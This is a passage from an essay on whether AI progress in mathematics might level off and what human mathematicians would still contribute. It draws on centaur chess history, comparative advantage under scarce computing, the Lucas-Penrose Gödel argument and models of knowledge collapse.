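So far the deliberate delays have been short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A deliberate plateau would require an agreement that all the leading companies kept, probably backed by government rules, because competitors can continue while one company waits. As of early December, the United States had proposals for such rules but no law.

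### Running out of things to score

Reinforcement learning kept AI improving through the years when pretraining hardly advanced, but Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that it uses computing power inefficiently. A model learns something from every token in pretraining, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and then receive a single score. Ord also thought the era of scaling up pretraining was over, which the 2026 models contradict, but his point about efficiency doesn't depend on that.

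Reinforcement learning needs results that can be scored, which open-ended research rarely provides. This makes a partial plateau more likely than a general one. Epoch AI found a hint of this when it examined four measures of AI capabilities. Progress sped up on three of them around the time reasoning models arrived, but showed no sign of acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at conditions like these. If that is right, AI improves fastest on what developers train it to do, and the gains don't fully carry over to other tasks.

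AI's ability to ask questions could therefore level off while its ability to prove things is still improving. There is no direct evidence that this has happened. The few experiments in which machines pose questions used different models and methods, and nobody has repeated any one of them often enough to show a trend.

### Could AI stay uneven?

Litt gives another reason AI might leave room for people for a long time. He says mathematicians differ more in their particular strengths than in overall ability. He doubts that anyone else could prove exactly the theorems he proves, and in his view having a mathematician as strong as Maxim Kontsevich doesn't make the others useless. He suggests thinking of an AI model as one more mathematician, with its own strengths and weaknesses. There were only three or four leading models when he said this, and they tended to solve the same problems, so together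 they offered much less variety than people do.

Litt also thinks people have an advantage with new ideas. When mathematicians meet an unfamiliar object, they try examples and special cases for months until they have a feeling for it, which he calls making friends with it. One such object is *Gestalten*, a new kind of space that Peter Scholze has been developing. Litt said a model could look up the paper but couldn't get to know the object unless somebody trained a new model, which costs far more than asking a person to learn the subject.

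Part of this argument has not held up. Litt thought models were weak in number theory, but within a year or so Claude had helped prove the field's most famous conjecture. OpenAI's October papers also covered many fields. Differences in AI's performance between subjects seem to shrink quickly once companies put enough computing into them, although Calegari found little progress in OpenAI's papers on the central problems of the Langlands program. The point about new objects has held up better, because most of AI's successes relied on concepts already in print. That point would weaken if models learned to retain their discoveries from one week to the next. Even Litt thought it very likely that machines would have advantages over people in many areas of mathematics within 15 or 20 years.

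*Future of Math with AI, According to Mathematicians* (Yang, Mulat and Chen, 2026) summarizes the mathematician Kyler Siegel's distinction between two kinds of mathematical superintelligence. In the first, AI is better than people, but people and AI together are better still. In the second, adding people makes no difference. Litt's uneven AI would be the first kind. Chess was in a similar stage for some years after Deep Blue, when a strong player with an engine could beat the engine alone. Engines then improved until the player had nothing to add.

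## What a plateau would imply

How long people could keep contributing to AI's research depends on what AI can do when it stops improving. It might be able to prove almost anything but still ask poor questions. It might ask good questions in existing fields but never build a new theory. Or it might surpass people at all of this before levelling off. Its ability might also keep growing while computing power stays scarce, so the limit would be how much AI anyone can run.

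| Where progress stops | Needed for production? | Needed for direction? | Needed for the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves stated problems but asks poor questions | Not for proofs | Yes | If the aim is human understanding |
| AI asks good questions in known fields but builds no new theory | Only for new theories | For opening new fields | If the aim is human understanding |
| AI surpasses people at everything, then levels off | No | Only to say what they want | If the aim is human understanding |
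| AI keeps improving but computing is scarce | Yes, while their work saves enough computing | To say what they want and share out the computing | If the aim is human understanding |

The last column is the same in every row because it depends on what people value, while the other two depend heavily on where AI progress stops.

### If people still supply the questions or the theories

In May 2026, Aaronson wondered whether mathematicians would be left with, at most, deciding which questions interest them and understanding the answers. In that world, AI would be excellent at proving things but bad at asking questions. A mathematician could submit a conjecture in the evening and have a proof or a counterexample by morning. Fast answers would also give people much more practice at asking questions. If Euler could have asked such a machine whether his formula holds for every solid, it might have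 produced the picture frame as a counterexample within the hour, but someone would still have had to decide that the exceptions deserved a theory.

This division of labor wouldn't necessarily keep everyone employed. Suppose a mathematician used to spend two months choosing and stating a problem and ten months solving it. If AI did the solving, the same person could pose six problems a year. Universities could then get six times as many results, or the same number from a sixth of the staff.

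If AI also asked good questions within known fields, people would mainly contribute new frameworks. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* quotes Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind for the view that language models "can't jump", meaning that they combine existing insights well but don't make truly new leaps. Runge describes what people would add in that case by defining a machine's horizon as

H = all statements T for which p(T | B) ≥ p₀,

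where p(T | B) is again the machine's chance of proving T within a computing budget B, and p₀ is a threshold such as ½. A theorem that the machine proves in 60 of 100 attempts is inside this horizon, and one it proves in five is outside. A new theory brings more theorems inside. Runge advises people who want to build one to limit their use of the machine, because anyone who follows it too closely may never leave the territory it has already explored.

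Very few people build theories on the scale of Langlands's, so research might depend on a few dozen people in each generation. But nobody can identify them at eighteen, so a society that wanted them would have to train many more.

### How long chess players could help their engines

A person and a machine can do better together than the person would alone without doing better than the machine. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a survey of chess research, therefore measures what teamwork adds as

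gain = P(team) − the larger of P(person) and P(machine),

where P is performance. If a player scores 20% against some opponent, an engine scores 60% and the two together score 55%, the engine has helped the player enormously, but it would have done better by itself. The survey cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that AI improved people's results on average but that teams did no better on average than their stronger member.

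Garry Kasparov introduced chess with engine assistance in 1998. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the highest-rated program overtook the highest-rated person in 2006. People could still help, though. A series of "freestyle" tournaments from 2005 to 2008 let players use any assistance they liked, and *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that human-machine teams outperformed both the best people and the best machines.

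Kenneth Regan's data in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* are less one-sided. Regan used a later engine to judge 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers alone. Of the 50 performances that matched the engine's choice of move most often, 42 came from freestyle events. But the average error was slightly larger for freestyle entries than for computers alone.

Some players helped by looking further ahead than the engines could calculate. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards, a world champion in correspondence chess, which allows days for each move, describes a position in which engines of the time recommended a line that left White a pawn ahead. The extra pawn was worthless because Black could set up a blockade that White could never break. Edwards found a different move that led to a won ending too far ahead for the engines to calculate.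 Players also compared several engines and investigated wherever the recommendations differed. The economist Tyler Cowen called this contribution "a biggie" in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for* (2013).

By then, some players suspected that people no longer added anything in 90-minute games, although they still did with a day per move. After a $20,000 tournament in 2017, a poster in the forum thread *$20,000 ICUC* called the gap between the two leading players, both human-engine teams, and the best engines "negligible". Another poster, who had played in the tournament, still believed it had helped to compare engines and follow a hunch about when to attack.

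People kept an edge for longer in correspondence chess, where the rules allow engines, until neural-network engines removed most of it. Edwards won only two games in the final that made him world champion in 2022, one of them because of a clerical error. The next final started in November 2022, and Uski (2023) pointed out in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* that the first 55 games had all been draws. Another poster replied that the only win might come from somebody miscopying an engine's move. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) counts 126 draws and ten wins in that final, all ten because one player had died. Ten people shared the title. In the following final, 54% of the games had finished by August 2026, all of them draws, according to Tani's report for 2026.

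People stopped adding obvious strength to chess engines between about 2013 and 2017 in 90-minute games, and around 2022 in correspondence chess. These dates are roughly 7 to 16 years after the best program overtook the best human player. *gwern about centaurs*, by avturchin, quotes the writer Gwern, who puts the whole era of human-engine teams at barely a decade.

The draws are weaker evidence than they look, because chess is probably a draw if neither side makes a mistake, which may leave no room for anyone to show an advantage. A better test would be a team against the same engine running alone on the same computer. Research has no result like a draw that caps how well anyone can do. Someone who replied to Gwern's comment also doubted that lessons from a game with limited options and no hidden information apply to everything else. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov had been happy to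 generalize from chess while the teams were winning.

Human-machine teams might also last longer after a plateau than they did in chess, where players lost their edge because engines kept improving. But people can automate a human contribution without a better model. *Modeling the Centaur* combined a strong engine with a program that imitates human players, and trained a network to choose between them at each move. The network had no built-in chess knowledge, yet it chose better than an expert. In mathematics, someone could have a model that asks mostly poor questions produce a million of them, then train a filter good enough to pick out the good ones. That would end people's role in asking questions without any improvement in the model.

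### If AI surpasses people and then levels off

If AI plateaued above human level, it would keep its existing lead over humans, though the lead would stop growing. A company would have no reason to hire a mathematician over a machine that does the same work better and more cheaply just because next year's machine will be no better.

People could try to catch up by learning from the machines. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* describes an experiment in which Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from the chess program AlphaZero that do not appear in human games and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who then played better. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to understand what machines know, but it brings people closer to the machine's level without taking them past it. Even after their ability stopped growing, machines would still prove new theorems every day and could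 use all of them the next day, so human researchers would be trying to catch up with a growing body of results.

The cost of running AI models could also keep falling during a plateau. Developers might find no way to make models more capable but many ways to run the same model on less hardware, which would make AI cheaper than people at tasks where people had still been competitive.

Human supervision might make the research worse. Suppose an AI chooses between two lines of research and is right in 95 of 100 cases. A reviewer catches three of the five mistakes but also overrules ten of the correct choices. The team is then right in 88 cases. To help, the reviewer would have to be much better at telling which choices to overrule, and that gets harder as the AI's choices improve.

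People would keep one part of directing research, which is saying what they want. A patient who cannot judge between two treatments can still say whether a longer life matters more to them than a comfortable one. Similarly, someone who loves prime numbers could ask for research on primes, and this would not be a mistake even if a machine had perfect taste in research. But people can express such preferences without research training or a career in mathematics.

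### If computing stays scarce

People can still do useful work even if a machine is better than they are at everything. David Ricardo explained why in 1817, using the example of English cloth and Portuguese wine. Under the principle economists call *comparative advantage*, when time is limited, each party should do the work that requires it to give up the least value elsewhere.

Suppose every result requires one good question and one proof. A machine needs 15 minutes to find the question and 3 minutes for the proof, while a person needs an hour for the question and 100 hours for the proof. The machine is 2,000 times as fast at proving but only four times as fast at finding the question.

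If a machine has 100 hours of computing time and needs 18 minutes per result, it produces 333 results on its own. If people spend 200 hours asking questions, they save 50 hours of computing time, enough for another 167 results. If they spend those 200 hours on proofs instead, they finish two and save six minutes of computing time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the value of human work changes with circumstances.

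| Situation | Machine alone | With 200 hours of human asking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 333 | 500 | +167 |
| Machine ten times as fast at both tasks, or ten times as much computing | 3,333 | 3,500 | +167 |
| Machine ten times as fast at asking only | 1,333 | 1,400 | +67 |
| Machine must spend 12 minutes checking each human question | 333 | 367 | +33 |
| Machine must spend 18 minutes checking each human question | 333 | 300 | −33 |

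When the machine gets ten times as fast at both tasks, people add as many results as before, but their share of the total falls from a third to about 5%. Checking is a bigger threat to the human contribution, because a good human question saves only 15 minutes of computing. If the machine takes longer than that to check whether a question is good, it does better to ignore human questions. The same is true if each check takes only six minutes but two out of three human questions are bad.

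Even when people add something, it may be worth very little. If computing costs $40 an hour and a person spends an hour on a question that saves 15 minutes of it, that hour of work is worth at most $10. If computing falls to $4 an hour, the same work is worth at most $1. Even if comparative advantage lets people contribute, they may not earn enough from it to live on.

Current prices suggest that computing is not scarce enough to protect many researchers. The agents that wrote conjectures about Wythoff Nim and other topics each had $7 of computing. Their conjectures may well be worse than a mathematician's, but if they were equally good, a mathematician would be competing with $7 of computing. Scarcity would matter more if a machine needed thousands of hours of exploration to find a really good question, because a person who found one in a few months would then save a lot of money on computing.

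If computing were scarce, somebody would also have to decide which questions get it. According to Yang and colleagues, the mathematician Kyler Siegel's scenarios raise the question of who allocates computing even when people add nothing to the mathematics. Runge proposes a public machine on which every mathematician has the same budget. The machine might choose problems better than its users, but they would control what it worked on. People would then direct research because they had a right to, whether or not they were good at it.

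### What a plateau would prove

Many readers of Aaronson's May post dismissed the latest results and expected AI to fail at deeper mathematics. Aaronson replied, "what exactly do they think the ceiling will be, and why?" A plateau might show where the ceiling is, but it would not by itself explain why it is there.

The best-known attempt to prove that there must be a ceiling uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The philosopher John Lucas published it in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In outline:

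1. Suppose some machine can prove exactly the statements about whole numbers that a human mathematician can know to be true. Call its formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, Gödel's statement G, which amounts to "F has no proof of G", is true, and F cannot prove it.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician knows something the machine can't prove, and no machine can match the mathematician.

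The usual objection, which Hilary Putnam raised in 1960, is that the third step is too strong. Gödel showed that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. The mathematician can see that, but F can generally prove it too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. F is supposed to capture everything a mathematician can know about numbers, so it might have billions of rules, too many for anyone to survey. Our reasoning could match F even if we couldn't recognize F or confirm that it is consistent.

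People are also poor judges of consistency. Gottlob Frege believed in his own axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. Gödel's theorem limits only machines that never contradict themselves, and language models often contradict themselves. Alan Turing made this point in 1947, when he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

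Penrose has replied to some of these objections, but few logicians accept his argument. Even if it worked, it would establish a limit on what machines can prove, which is what AI now does best, but not on their ability to ask good questions. To explain the human advantage physically, Penrose and Stuart Hameroff proposed that microtubules, tiny tubes inside brain cells, use quantum effects that no computer can imitate. Aaronson had this theory in mind when he asked about the ceiling. If brains follow laws that a computer can simulate, some possible program can do whatever mathematicians do, though it might be hopelessly slow or impossible for us to find.

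A stall in one method is therefore weak evidence of a limit in principle. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that machines can never build theories. If so, AI is certain to stall before it builds any. If not, you think there is still a 40% chance of such a stall, because money, data or good ideas might run out. When the stall comes, the chance of a limit in principle rises to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40) ≈ 12%.

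A stall that lasted for decades, while computing stayed cheap and researchers tried many different designs, would be harder to explain without a limit in principle. If you gave such a stall only a 5% chance of happening without one, the same calculation would put the probability of a limit at about 51%.

Chess shows why it matters whether researchers have tried a different design. The engines that misjudged Edwards's blockade relied mainly on searching through huge numbers of moves. Within a few years, engines with neural networks could judge many such positions far better, so the weakness was not common to all engines. A plateau in language models might likewise be specific to language models.

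### A plateau that automation brings on itself

If AI levels off while it still depends on human questions or theories, research could also stall because people stop learning to supply them. Students used to learn to ask questions partly by solving easy ones, and Understanding AI points out that AI can now solve many of the problems that advisers used to give them for practice. Governments may also cut funding if they conclude that machines have made mathematicians redundant. Boston Review reports that cuts to graduate programs in the United States eliminated 200 doctoral places in mathematics in 2026. AI did not necessarily cause those cuts, but they leave fewer people who might later supply new ideas.

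Expectations about AI could do more damage to research than AI itself. Students choose careers based on what they think the world will look like in ten years. If they expect AI to surpass them at everything by 2030, many won't go into research. If AI then levels off without learning to build theories, there will be too few researchers, and training new ones will take a decade.

Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar model a similar trap in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). In their model, people make good decisions by combining shared general knowledge with knowledge of their own situation. When they work to understand their own situation, they also add a little to the shared knowledge. AI that gives accurate personal advice gives them less reason to do this work. If the advice is accurate enough, and people cut back their efforts enough in response, the shared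 knowledge can eventually disappear even though everyone still gets good advice.

Doctoral students are in much the same position. A student who spends a year proving a lemma for a thesis may also produce a new definition that everyone can use. If AI proves the lemma in an hour, the student saves a year, but the definition may never appear. No single student loses much by skipping the work, and nobody intends to stop producing definitions.

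If people stopped building theories, the damage could stay hidden for years. Suppose existing theories put 10,000 worthwhile theorems within reach of AI, and AI proves 2,000 a year. It could continue at that rate for five years before running out. Anyone who measured progress by the number of theorems proved would see nothing wrong until then, and by that time some of the people who could have taught the next generation would have retired.

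A shortage of theory-builders would make them more valuable, which should attract new ones. But this incentive may be weak, because nobody can charge for the use of a definition. An AI company that paid to train theory-builders would help its competitors as much as itself, so the money would probably have to come from governments or donors. Even so, the stall need not be permanent, since AI tutors could help a new generation catch up. If machines learn to build theories themselves, people could stop learning mathematics without slowing its progress, although they would lose their own understanding of it.

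### If AI stopped improving today

If AI progress stopped in December 2026, AI would probably be somewhere between asking poor questions and asking good ones within known fields, so people would still have plenty to do. Daniel Litt, while conceding a major bet about AI's abilities, wrote that models "don't yet seem able to do certain kinds of high quality research", according to Noahpinion.

In August, Understanding AI judged that if progress stopped then, mathematics would keep its basic structure, with people concentrating on new ideas and leaving more of the routine work to AI. Etingof and Gerovitch wrote in October that even if AI stopped improving that day, nobody could practice mathematics in the old way. Both could be right, because people could keep supplying the ideas while almost everything about their daily work changed. OpenAI's hundreds of results in October and the proof of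 the Riemann hypothesis have also strengthened the case for drastic change since August.

Much of that change would come after the halt. OpenAI's October release covered attempts on about 4,000 problems, and the same models could work through many thousands more without improving. Etingof and Gerovitch expect the profession to change more slowly than AI does, because of high costs, restricted access and slow-moving institutions, so the profession would take years to adjust even to existing models. Hiring committees would still have to find out whether candidates understood their own papers, and advisers would still have to find first problems for their students that a 2026 model couldn't solve overnight.
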